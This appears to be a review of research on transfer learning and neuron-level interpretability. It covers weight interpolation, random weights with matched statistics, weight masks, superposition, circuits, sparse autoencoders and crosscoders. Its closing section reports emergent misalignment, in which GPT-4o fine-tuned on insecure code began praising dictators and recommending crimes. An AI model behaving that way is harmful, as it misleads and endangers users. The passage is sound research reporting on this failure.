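Linear interpolation between the weights of two networks gives one network at λ = 0, the other at λ = 1, and the average of their weights at λ = 0.5. If accuracy stays high at every λ from 0 to 1, the two networks lie in the same basin, a region of weights where the loss is low throughout. Accuracy stayed high between two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, but dropped clearly between two networks trained from scratch, even when they had started from identical random weights. On clip art, the distance between the weights was 178 for the pretrained pair and 822 for the pair trained from scratch.

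Fine-tuning therefore seems to keep the weights in the region that pretraining reached. This is consistent with feature reuse but doesn't prove it, because the pretrained networks also tended to work best with a lower learning rate, which by itself keeps weights close to where they started.

The drop between networks trained from scratch is weak evidence that they learned different features. Suppose neuron 1 detects wheels and neuron 2 detects faces in one network, and these roles are swapped in the other. The two networks compute the same thing, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that are each half wheel detector and half face detector.

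### Random weights with the right statistics

A more direct way to isolate the features is to discard them and keep the weight scale. Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, did this with four networks and five medical collections. They started each network from "transferred" weights (those learned on ImageNet), "matched" weights (random numbers with the same mean and variance in each layer as the learned weights) or ordinary random weights. From their scores one can work out how much of the gain depends on the learned weights themselves:

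share = (transferred − matched) / (transferred − random)

For example, DeiT-S, a small transformer that processes images as patches, scored 89.4 on photographs of the retina with transferred weights, 72.1 with matched weights and 68.4 with random ones. Transfer therefore gained 21.0 points, of which 17.3, or 82%, disappeared with matched weights. ResNet-50 scored 96.0, 95.9 and 94.8 in the same order on images of lymph-node tissue, so only 8% of its gain disappeared.

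In the table, the first number in each cell is the transfer gain, and the second is the part of that gain that depends on the learned weights. Both are in points on a scale of 0 to 100. DeiT-S and Swin-T are transformers, and Inception and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks.

| Collection (images) | DeiT-S | Swin-T | Inception | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina (3,662) | 21.0 / 17.3 | 21.7 / 18.4 | 3.8 / 7.7 | 4.3 / 4.0 |
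| Mammograms (10,239) | 4.2 / 5.4 | 6.3 / 6.1 | 1.6 / 3.2 | 3.8 / 2.4 |
| Skin lesions (25,331) | 24.8 / 21.7 | 23.6 / 17.9 | 9.0 / 12.9 | 13.1 / 16.0 |
| Chest X-rays (224,316) | 5.2 / 5.8 | 2.5 / 2.0 | 0.3 / 1.0 | 0.4 / 0.6 |
| Lymph nodes (327,680) | 4.1 / 4.6 | 3.2 / 2.0 | 0.2 / 0.2 | 1.2 / 0.1 |

In nine of the 20 cells, the second number is larger than the first, which means matched weights did worse than ordinary random weights. Weight statistics therefore explain none of the gain in those cells.

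All four networks gained most on skin lesions, the collection that most resembles ImageNet. The transformers gained more than the convolutional networks on every collection, and most of their gain depended on the learned weights. Transformers like DeiT lack the convolutional networks' built-in assumption that nearby pixels are related, so they have to learn this from data. When DeiT started from matched weights, it didn't learn to attend to nearby patches on these collections.

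Matsoukas and colleagues write that the small gains of convolutional networks on the two largest collections come mostly from weight statistics, as earlier work on chest X-rays had found. Their scores clearly fit this explanation in only one of the four cases, ResNet-50 on lymph nodes, where the gain of 1.2 points is not much larger than the variation between runs. In the other three cases there was hardly any gain.

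The share also covers more than feature reuse in the usual sense. It includes every property of the learned weights, such as correlations between them, except each layer's mean and variance. Some of these properties don't belong to any particular neuron.

### Benefits that a comparison of neurons would miss

*Localizing Transfer Between Memorization Tasks* examines transfer between tasks that seem to have no useful feature in common. The researchers pretrained a convolutional network on photographs with random labels, which it could only memorise, and then fine-tuned it on the same photographs with new random labels. After a warm-up of about five epochs (passes through the data), each further epoch of pretraining shortened fine-tuning by about one epoch. Pretraining on images of random coloured pixels also helped, and for a while each epoch of it shortened fine-tuning by more than one epoch.

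To find out which pretrained weights produced the benefit, the researchers kept one type of weight and reset the rest. Keeping only the last layer's weights, which had grown almost 24-fold in pretraining, preserved a substantial part of the benefit. The benefit disappeared when the researchers scaled these weights back to their original size.

A network with a single hidden neuron shows how scale can do this. Let the neuron's activation be h = wx and the network's output y = vh. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to y and η is the learning rate, one step of gradient descent on w changes it by

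Δw = −ηgvx

which changes the output by

Δy = vxΔw = −ηgv²x²

If pretraining has made v 20 times larger, the same step moves the output 400 times as far. Learning can then be much faster, as long as the steps don't overshoot. But pretraining hasn't changed w or the neuron's activation on any input, so someone who compared activations would conclude that nothing had transferred. They might also count the neuron's rapid change during fine-tuning as evidence against transfer.

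The convolutional weights had grown by only 14%, and their benefit survived rescaling, so it must come from their structure. This structure didn't depend entirely on individual neurons. Another experiment kept only the covariance of each layer's weights, which describes the input patterns that its neurons as a group respond to most, and randomized how each neuron combines those patterns. Some of the benefit remained after an adjustment to keep the layers compatible. Every neuron now had different weights, so a neuron-by-neuron comparison would have found little in common with the pretrained network.

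These results concern how fast networks memorise random labels, which have no pattern that could generalise to new images. They show that transfer is possible without useful features, but not how much of the gain in an ordinary task comes from this kind of transfer.

The benefit of pretraining can also come from parts of the network that a study of neurons leaves out. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tracked the weights of a three-layer transformer that predicts the output of a random-number generator. When the model had first trained on a smaller generator, its token embeddings (the vectors that represent its inputs) were usable almost immediately, so the deeper layers could start adapting at once. When the model trained from scratch, its deeper layers changed little until the embeddings had formed. The pretrained model also started much closer to its final weights,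 but this is partly because it trained for a quarter as many steps, so its weights had less time to change.

### The same controls in transformers

In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested whether weight scale explains transfer in small language-model transformers. They pretrained the models on procedural data, which are sequences generated by simple rules, such as nested brackets or lists to copy, and then fine-tuned them on other tasks. As a control, they shuffled the pretrained weights within each layer before fine-tuning, which keeps the values but destroys their arrangement.

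The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning. The recall task is to find the value that goes with a given marker in a long list, and the language task is to predict the last word of a passage from a children's story. The last column shows how much of the gain remains after shuffling.

| Task | Pretrained | Shuffled | Random | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.9 | 17.2 | 11.3 | 7% |
| Addition | 87.8 | 61.0 | 59.1 | 7% |
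| Reversed addition | 90.1 | 82.9 | 76.4 | 47% |
| Sorting | 98.7 | 94.2 | 82.7 | 72% |
| Language | 41.6 | 41.1 | 40.2 | 64% |

The arrangement of the weights accounts for almost the whole gain on recall and addition, while weights of the right sizes are enough to produce most of the gain on sorting and language. The percentages for reversed addition and language are rough, because accuracy on reversed addition varied widely between runs and the language gain was only 1.4 points.

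Keeping only some of the pretrained weights sometimes worked better than keeping all of them. After pretraining on the copying task, a model that kept all its weights reached only 18.8% on recall, while one that kept just the attention layers reached 99.0%. The pretrained MLP neurons or embeddings must have interfered. After pretraining on one kind of bracket data, the full model reached 98.3%, but attention layers alone gave 11.6% and MLP layers alone 8.7%, no better than random weights. Here the benefit may depend on layers that had adapted to each other, as in Yosinski's networks, or on the embeddings, which only the full model kept.

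In *Procedural Pretraining*, the same group (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) trained larger models, with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Starting with a little procedural data let these models reach the same loss with 55% of the usual web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics. More of the benefit came from MLP layers for natural language, and from attention layers for pure code. The MLP result is surprising because researchers often think MLP layers are where language models store facts, and procedural data contain no facts about the world.

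Jiang and colleagues say that simply rescaling the weights can't explain the benefits of transfer. Their control experiments, which used small transformers on algorithmic tasks, support this for tasks like recall. The experiments don't show whether it also holds for language, where the earlier paper's figures suggest that the scale of the weights matters more.

In *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026) pretrained small GPT-2-style models on music, artificial grammars, protein sequences or random numbers, then trained them on English, Dutch and Chinese. The random numbers were a control, with nothing to learn beyond their range. Of these sources, music and grammars helped most, and the best of these models needed only about 60% of the usual number of tokens to match the baseline's final loss. Random numbers also gave a modest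 but consistent improvement, so some of the gain doesn't require structure in the data. English Wikipedia helped far more than any of these sources, and it was the only pretraining data that reliably raised scores on language tests.

The models whose attention weights changed least during language training also had the lowest loss, with a correlation of 0.96 across conditions. Veitsman and colleagues suggest that pretraining had moved these models to a better starting point. But they measure the change relative to the size of the weights before language training, so a change of 5 counts as 50% if the weights had a size of 10, and as 33% if pretraining had raised that to 15. Pretraining could therefore reduce the measured change by making the weights larger, even if the starting point were no better. One condition is evidence against this being the whole explanation. Pretraining on a noisy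 kind of rule-based data changed the weights strongly, but they then shifted as much during language training as the baseline's did.

### Learning the same operation twice

The controls above test whether pretrained weights help. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) asked in *Are Neural Nets Modular?* whether a network uses the same weights when it has to do the same thing twice.

They train a network, freeze its weights, and give every weight a switch:

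w′ᵢ = bᵢwᵢ, where bᵢ is 0 or 1

A second round of training adjusts only the switches, using examples of one subtask. Each switch starts with a 90% probability of being on, and a penalty pushes it off unless its weight helps with the subtask. The penalty is set about as high as it can go before a mask trained on the full task loses accuracy. The weights that stay on form a subnetwork that can do the subtask on its own. Inverting the mask removes those weights and keeps the rest.

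In the double-addition task, the network receives four numbers and computes a + b and c + d, keeping only the last two digits of each sum. Each pair has its own inputs and outputs, but the operation is the same, so the hidden layers could learn it once and use it for both. The table shows accuracy after removing the weights that the mask selected for one pair; guessing would give 1% accuracy.

| Network | Pair 1's weights removed: pair 1 | pair 2 | Pair 2's weights removed: pair 1 | pair 2 |
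|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 20% | 94% | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM, both pairs at once | 2% | 100% | 99% | 2% |
| LSTM, one pair at a time | 4% | 96% | 99% | 3% |

Removing one pair's weights ruined performance on that pair and hardly affected the other, so the networks had learned addition twice in mostly separate weights. When the researchers edited a trained network so that its hidden layers no longer distinguished the pairs, the masks for the two pairs overlapped almost completely, which shows that the method can detect sharing when it exists. The edit also shows that one set of hidden weights would have been enough for both pairs.

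Some of the separation is built into the task, because each pair has its own inputs and outputs. When the researchers inverted the masks only in the hidden layers, the feedforward network's accuracy on the other pair fell to 62% or 63%, although the LSTM that saw both pairs at once still scored at least 97%. When they left the input and output layers complete and removed one pair's hidden weights, the network still got about 90% on both pairs, so the hidden layers evidently contained spare subnetworks that could add. A mask therefore identifies one set of weights that is enough for a task, not every weight the network could use for it.

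Csordás and colleagues trained networks to add or multiply through the same inputs and outputs. The two operations shared many weights, especially in the first and last layers. Removing the multiplication weights from the feedforward network cut its accuracy on addition to 20%, partly because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Still, they conclude that sharing depended more on where the inputs and outputs were than on how similar the operations were. This strengthens the concern that tasks in an overlap study may share neurons because their answers have the same form.

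They found a similar lack of reuse when a network learned tasks one after another. Each task was to recognise handwritten digits whose pixels had been scrambled in a different fixed order. A new first layer can undo the scrambling, so all the later layers could be reused for every task. The researchers reset the first layer for each task, froze the other weights that earlier tasks had used, and trained a mask to select from the frozen and free weights. Until the free weights ran out, the tasks shared less than 20% of their weights, although full reuse would have given 100%. Making the masks favour old weights at the start increased sharing considerably in the later layers. The experiment measures whether training leads the network to reuse old weights, but not how much accuracy or speed it would gain by doing so.

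Khanna, Vaidyanath and Velu (2023), in *Differentiable Weight Masks for Domain Transfer*, froze the final-layer weights that a mask had selected for one style of picture, such as sketches (the source task), and trained the rest on another style (the target task). Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the network forgot less of the source task but did worse on the target task. Some of the weights that served the source task apparently needed to change for the target task.

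### Shared neurons without shared weights

Csordás and colleagues studied weights because they think neurons can be misleading. Two tasks can use the same neuron but rely on different weights into it, in which case the neuron is little more than a "wire" that carries both signals.

Take a neuron with two inputs:

activation = max(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, 0)

Suppose a neuron has input weights w₁ = 1.5 and w₂ = 3, and task A uses only the first input while task B uses only the second. An input of (2, 0) on task A gives an activation of 3, and so does an input of (0, 1) on task B. The neuron is equally active on both tasks, so an overlap score would count it as shared. Ablating it would also damage both tasks if later layers use it for both. But setting w₁ to zero affects only task A, and setting w₂ to zero affects only task B.

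Now suppose the network learned task A first, and both weights started at 0.1. Training on A raises w₁ to 1.5 but leaves w₂ at 0.1, because x₂ is always zero on this task and so the gradient for w₂ is zero. When training on B begins, the neuron's activation on (0, 1) is therefore 0.1, the same as in an untrained network, and w₂ still has to be learned. Only the neuron's outgoing weights can transfer, and they help only if they push the output in a direction that is useful for B.

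The inputs to a transformer's neurons rarely separate this cleanly by task, and when they don't, even a weight mask can overstate what two tasks share. Suppose task A's inputs vary along the direction (1, 1) and task B's along (1, −1). Training on A changes a neuron's weights from (1, −1) to (3, 1). The neuron's response to task A's direction rises from 0 to 4, but its response to task B's direction stays at 2, even though both weights changed and both tasks use both weights.

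### How far this applies to large language models

Weight scale can't be the main reason that pretraining helps a large language model. A network of the same size, trained from random weights on a few thousand questions, would barely learn to write a sentence, however large its weights were. Scale is a more plausible explanation for smaller gains, such as a few points on mathematics after extra training on code. A counterpart of Yosinski's control would give another copy of the model the same amount of extra training on ordinary text. If that copy improves as much on mathematics, the code wasn't responsible for the gain.

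In image networks, the share of the gain that depended on learned weights varied widely with the task, and so did the share that remained after shuffling in small transformers. Researchers would therefore have to run the control for each pair of tasks they want to explain, rather than rely on a figure from image networks.

The double-addition result applies only in part to transformers. An MLP layer uses the same weights at every token position, so a transformer can compute two sums at different positions with the same neurons without having to learn to share them. Csordás and colleagues point out that this works only within a layer. To compute a × b × c, the model must finish one multiplication before starting the next, so the second happens in a later layer with its own weights. They also found that networks share more weights when they have less spare capacity, so a language model may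 share more than a network that only adds, because it has far more to learn for its size. But small transformers showed a similar failure on school mathematics. When the researchers kept only the weights needed for easy problems, accuracy fell on harder problems that follow the same rules.

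## Whether single neurons are the right unit

Most of the methods described so far assume that single neurons can be interpreted on their own, which many researchers doubt. A network may store one concept across many neurons and use each of those neurons for many other concepts. A list of the neurons that two tasks share would then reveal little about what the tasks have in common.

### More features than neurons

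Researchers often treat a layer's activations as a vector with one coordinate per neuron, and a feature of the input, such as having a plural subject, as a direction in that vector space. A single neuron represents the feature alone if the direction runs along that neuron's axis. Otherwise, several neurons represent it together, which is called a distributed representation.

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has four neurons and represents each feature with a different pair of them. There are six possible pairs, so it can represent six features. When the feature for neurons 1 and 2 is present, those two have an activation of 1 and the others have 0. A later layer can detect the feature by computing

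max(n₁ + n₂ − 1, 0)

which gives 1. The same calculation for neurons 1 and 3 gives 0, so the two features don't get confused. Each neuron helps represent three features, and if these are unrelated, the neuron is polysemantic.

Superposition causes interference between features. If the feature for neurons 1 and 2 occurs together with the one for neurons 3 and 4, all four neurons are active and all six features seem to be present. Superposition therefore works best when features are rare. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were common, the networks stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, they stored four, and at 90% they stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

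Superposition is a problem for both overlap scores and ablations. Suppose task A uses a feature represented by neurons 1 and 2 together, and task B uses a different feature represented by neurons 1 and 3. The Jaccard overlap is 1/3, and ablating neuron 1 ruins both tasks, but the tasks share no feature, so learning A may not help with B.

How often this happens depends partly on how many features a network represents, which nobody knows how to count. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that features can't each have their own neuron if there are more features than neurons. It also notes that some features have a more complicated geometry than a single direction. Researchers don't agree on what a feature is. Elhage and colleagues' working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron.

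### Rotating the neurons

Overlap can also change when the information in a layer stays exactly the same. Take a layer with two neurons. Neuron 1 holds the value a of a feature that only task A uses, and neuron 2 holds the value b of a feature that only task B uses. The tasks have no neurons in common, so their overlap is 0. Now rotate the space by 45 degrees:

n₁ = (a − b)/√2

n₂ = (a + b)/√2

| Input | Original neurons | Rotated neurons |
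|---|---|---|
| Task A, with a = 2 and b = 0 | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Task B, with a = 0 and b = 2 | (0, 2) | (−1.41, 1.41) |

Both tasks now use both neurons, so their overlap is 1. The next layer can still recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/√2 and b as (n₂ − n₁)/√2, so no information has been lost.

Ablation also gives a different result after the rotation. In the original layer, setting neuron 1 to zero removes task A's feature and leaves task B's unchanged. In the rotated layer, it changes task A's activations to (0, 1.41), which the next layer decodes as a = 1 and b = 1. Task A's feature has lost half its value, and a false signal for task B's feature has appeared. The same happens on task B. An experimenter would conclude that the tasks depend on separate neurons in one network and on the same neurons in the other.

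The angle between the two tasks' activation vectors is 90 degrees in both cases, so comparing whole vectors avoids the problem that arises when comparing sets of neurons.

### Why MLP neurons are harder to rotate

The rotation above didn't change what the network computes because the next layer could undo it. In an MLP layer, the nonlinearity prevents this. Suppose the layer rotates its values before replacing negative numbers with zero. On task B, the rotated values (−1.41, 1.41) become (0, 1.41). Undoing the rotation then gives a = 1 and b = 1 instead of a = 0 and b = 2, so the rotated network no longer computes the same function.

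The neurons' axes are therefore special in an MLP layer, and researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. This makes features more likely to align with neurons during training, but doesn't guarantee that they will. The layer with six features and four neurons could exist even with the nonlinearity.

By contrast, the architecture does not fix the axes of the residual stream, the running vector that every transformer block reads from and adds to. Blocks read and write through linear maps, so one can rotate everything they write and undo the rotation whenever they read. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, did this to a model with 200 million parameters, after changing its normalisation step to treat all directions alike. The loss changed by less than it varies between random seeds.

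In practice, the residual stream's coordinates are not completely arbitrary. In a typical layer of the original model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. A random choice of axes would have spread these extremes across many coordinates. When the researchers built random rotations into new models before training, the models learned just as well, but the stream's activations no longer had these extremes. The researchers suspect that the extremes come from the Adam optimiser, a common training algorithm that scales the update to each weight separately.

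Several older studies use "neuron" to mean a coordinate of the residual stream, and some of the channels that Jin and colleagues copied between models are also residual stream coordinates. Rotation is a much more serious objection to those studies than to ones that use MLP neurons.

### Early doubts about single neurons

In 2018, many researchers assumed that a neuron with an obvious preference, such as one that responds only to cats, must be important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested this in three image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity:

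selectivity = (highest class average − average over other classes) / (their sum)

A unit whose activation averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss on new images rose. In a network for handwritten digits, selectivity was almost uncorrelated with this increase (a rank correlation of 0.095). In a network for small colour photographs, zeroing more selective units tended to raise the loss less (a correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. The selectivity index can't detect a unit that carries a little information about every class, but mutual information, which can, gave similar results.

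The average drop in accuracy after removing a unit can hide that unit's importance to particular classes. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that some units matter a lot for particular classes. It also found that removing a unit affected particular classes more selectively than removing a random direction, obtained by rotating the activation space. This is direct evidence that the neurons' axes are special in these networks, although the difference between units and random directions was small for overall accuracy.

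Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, compared three measures of a unit's importance in small classifiers of digits, Japanese characters and clothing: the size of its activation, its selectivity, and the effect of ablating it. The units most selective for a class were not necessarily the most active on it, and ablating some units improved accuracy on a class. The researchers concluded that none of the three measures is sufficient alone. They relied mainly on how the measures looked on two-dimensional maps of the neurons, so the result is suggestive, but it agrees with TX-Ray's finding that activation poorly predicts the effect of removal. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) adds that ablating single units can't show whether a network needed to learn selective units.

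A neuron's apparent meaning can also depend on the text a researcher uses. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated each neuron in BERT, an early language model. In one collection, the sentences for neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs; in Wikipedia, they began with a date; and in novels, they described someone taking out an object. The model was the same each time, but neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections.

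This is a warning for any study that describes a neuron on source text and then on target text, as Rethmeier and colleagues did with Wikipedia and film reviews. A neuron may seem to have changed its function when only the text has changed. It may also seem to have kept its function when it shows the same pattern only because the two collections are alike.

The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final hidden state, not MLP neurons. Two annotators both found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 80% of these neurons and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of random groups of sentences. The similar rates for neurons and random directions are what one would expect if the coordinates had no special meaning. But some patterns did hold across all four collections. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would give, the word became steadily more common,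 or steadily less common, as the neuron's activation rose.

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property, such as grammatical gender, from a model's activations. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) identifies two problems with ranking neurons by how well a probe can use them. The first is that accuracy depends on the probe as well as on the neurons. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a deliberately reversed ranking than another did with its own best ranking.

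The second problem is that a model may not use the information a probe finds. Antverg and Belinkov tested this by changing the 50 top-ranked neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 of multilingual BERT. Setting them to zero made only 1% of the model's word predictions wrong. Shifting them towards their averages for the other gender made 49% wrong, and in 37% of all cases the model produced the right word in the wrong gender. Changing the neurons that one of the probes ranked as most informative had less effect than changing neurons chosen by the difference between their averages for the two genders. However, the shifts were up to eight times that difference, so although they show that later layers can respond to these neurons, they don't show how heavily the model normally relies on them.

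### A circuit of 200 neurons

For several years, doubts like these led many researchers to study sparse autoencoder (SAE) features instead of neurons. An SAE turns an activation vector into a much longer list of feature values, most of them zero, and uses that list to approximate the original vector. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) supports using SAEs with evidence from Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model. For 82% of the SAE features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature, and randomly chosen features were easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons.

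Arora and colleagues asked whether neurons are really worse for explaining what a model does. They looked for circuits, small sets of neurons or features that account for the model's behaviour on a task. They studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, using four kinds of sentence. For each kind, they selected the circuit using 300 sentence pairs and tested it on 40 others.

Two measures describe how good a circuit is. Let m be the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one. Ablating a neuron here means setting its activation to its average.

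faithfulness = (m with only the circuit intact − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

completeness = (m with only the circuit ablated − m with everything ablated) / (m of the whole model − m with everything ablated)

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is enough by itself, and a completeness of 0, because nothing useful remains without it. For example, suppose m is 5 for the whole model and 1 when everything is ablated. If the circuit alone gives 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If ablating only the circuit gives 1.2, its completeness is 0.2/4, or 0.05. A faithful circuit with a completeness of 0.8 would suggest that other neurons can do the same job.

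To choose the neurons, the researchers first used integrated gradients. Attribution patching, which Han and colleagues used, takes the gradient at one point, while integrated gradients averages it over the whole range between a neuron's two activations:

score = (a − a′) × average of ∂m/∂v for v from a′ to a

Suppose a is 2, a′ is 0, and m increases one-for-one with the activation up to 1, then stays constant. The gradient at 2 is zero, so attribution patching gives the neuron a score of zero. But the average gradient between 0 and 2 is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in activation, 2, gives an integrated score of 1, which is the true effect. Arora and colleagues approximated the average gradient with ten steps, each requiring a separate backward pass. The method can also be noisy in deep networks.

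RelP gave better results and needs only one backward pass. It treats the network as if it were linear near the current input. The activation function in Llama multiplies its input x by a factor σ(x), and RelP computes gradients as though that factor were constant. It does the same for attention weights and for the divisor in each normalisation step. Where the network multiplies two numbers, RelP also halves the gradient. If the numbers are 2 and 3, multiplying each by its ordinary gradient gives 6 and 6, although the product is only 6. Halving gives 3 and 3, which add up to 6. These changes affect only the scores, and the final tests use the original model.

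With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and neuron circuits were about as small as circuits made of SAE features. Circuits made from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made from the coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which has no privileged basis, so some of the earlier pessimism about neurons probably came from using the wrong coordinates.

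The attention layers keep running alongside these 200 neurons, and the other MLP neurons still contribute their average activations. The circuit can therefore leave out essential neurons whose activations are constant, as can the sets that Han and colleagues selected. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each token position, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower than 200.

### What SAE features cost

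If neuron circuits and SAE circuits are equally small, neurons have some practical advantages. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the part it misses may affect the model's behavior. In these experiments, the SAE circuits could include this error as a separate component, which is hard to interpret.

SAE features also tend to split. A small SAE might have one feature for dogs, while a larger one has separate features for dogs in news reports and dogs in stories. Two tasks that both involve dogs could have an overlap of 1 with the first SAE and 0 with the second. A related problem is absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one has taken over part of its role. An overlap score based on SAE features therefore depends on the SAE as well as on the model. Neurons are part of the model, and neuron 500 is still the same unit after fine-tuning,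 even if its function has changed.

### Few neurons, but how many meanings?

A small circuit shows that few neurons matter for one task, but each of those neurons may also matter for many other things. In the layer with six features and four neurons, every feature has a perfect circuit of two neurons, yet every neuron belongs to the circuits for three features. A neuron in the agreement circuit might likewise respond to both plural subjects and closing brackets in computer code. Because the agreement sentences contain no code, the neuron would appear to respond only to plural subjects.

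A small circuit also does not show that a neuron represents the same thing on a second task. If the same neuron appeared in a circuit for code, it would count as shared even if it detected plurals in one case and brackets in the other. One could check this by swapping activations between sentences that differ only in grammatical number, then between pieces of code that differ only in their brackets. If both swaps change the answer through the same neuron, the next step is to test whether a single property explains both effects.

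Arora and colleagues' second experiment comes closer to testing meaning. They traced how an instruction-tuned Llama answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" From 257 neurons with high scores, they chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the strength of one neuron in layer 23 could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state on most of 50 such questions. That neuron had a consistent role across the questions, but the questions all had the same form.

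Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but learn to imitate what an MLP layer does to its input instead of reconstructing a single vector. They found many features that nearly duplicated individual neurons, with similar input and output directions. These "neuron features" accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations in the later layers of the Gemma 3 models, but were much less common in early layers.

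The non-neuron features were less reliable. Two transcoders trained from different random seeds, each with about 32,000 features, shared only 9,800 features, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With about a million features each, the number shared rose only to 22,000. Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the similarity in how the transcoder and the real layer respond to small changes in the input.

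But neurons had clear meanings only when they were strongly active. Their strongest activations were about as easy to tell apart by meaning as those of transcoder features, while their wider range of activations mixed several meanings. The ON and LAPE scores count every activation above zero, so they include this mixture. An overlap between two tasks' strongest activations would be easier to interpret.

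Transcoders also found concepts that neurons missed. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, the researchers chose the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected it. The text that most strongly activated the feature contained the phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most strongly activated the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons detected the phrases with an average AUROC of 0.988. A neuron can therefore detect a phrase very well on a test set and still respond most strongly to something else, which is a reason for caution about skill neurons chosen by their accuracy.

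### Comparing features before and after fine-tuning

SAEs trained separately on two models may learn different features, so researchers often use a crosscoder to study fine-tuning. A crosscoder learns one shared set of features but gives each feature two vectors, one for rebuilding each model's activations. If a feature's vector is long for the fine-tuned model and zero for the original, fine-tuning seems to have created that feature.

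Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this can be an illusion. Standard crosscoders pay a penalty for the length of each vector, to keep the list of active features short. Suppose a feature has true strength c in one model and the crosscoder gives it strength d. When the feature's activation is 1, the loss is

(c − d)² + λd

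which is lowest at d = c − λ/2, or at zero if that is negative. With λ at 0.4, a feature of strength 0.2 in the original model and 1 in the chat model gets strengths of 0 and 0.8. It looks new, although fine-tuning only made it stronger. A second error occurs when the crosscoder represents the same concept with one feature in the chat model and with a different combination of features in the original.

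Minder and colleagues found that these errors affected many of the 3,176 features that seemed unique to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. A crosscoder that limits the number of active features instead of penalising length largely avoided the errors and still found some features specific to the chat model, including several related to refusing requests. Small changes are harder to find. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves some features for differences between the models. It found relevant features in all ten narrowly fine-tuned models tested, while an earlier method succeeded on six.

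In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders to study a measured gain. They trained two copies of each model on the same data, one to imitate worked solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers. The table gives accuracy on a maths test and two tests of general knowledge.

| Model | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
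|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, imitation | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reinforcement | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Most features were about equally strong before and after both kinds of training. Shi and colleagues also report that imitation added many specialised features, but some of these may not be new. Their crosscoder uses the length penalty that Minder and colleagues criticised, which tends to make shared features look unique to one model. The finding that most features are shared is more reliable, because this bias would lead to undercounting shared features.

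To explain the gain, they took questions that the reinforced model got right and the original got wrong, and selected features that were more active in the reinforced model on every task. Disabling these features made the reinforced model worse, and strengthening them made the original model better. This work comes closer to explaining transfer than most neuron studies do, because it compares models with different training histories and intervenes in both.

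However, the features may have more to do with giving answers in the right form than with reasoning. CommonsenseQA has five options, so the original Qwen3-4B was only guessing, or failing to answer as the test required. Qwen2.5-7B already scored 77.6 and gained nothing from reinforcement learning. If training had mainly taught the model how to present an answer, we would also expect features that help on every task. It would help to test this by disabling the same features in the original model on questions it already answers correctly. If it loses as much accuracy as the reinforced model, both models need those features to answer at all, and the reinforced model's loss is weak evidence about where its gain came from.

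## Explaining why narrow fine-tuning changes behaviour broadly

Bad behaviour can also transfer from one task to others. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful answers in one narrow domain (the source task) also starts to behave badly on unrelated prompts (the target task).

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests paired with insecure code. The model began to praise dictators and recommend crimes. Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) that 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of its answers to a wider set of 48. Most of the effect disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security course, so the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself.

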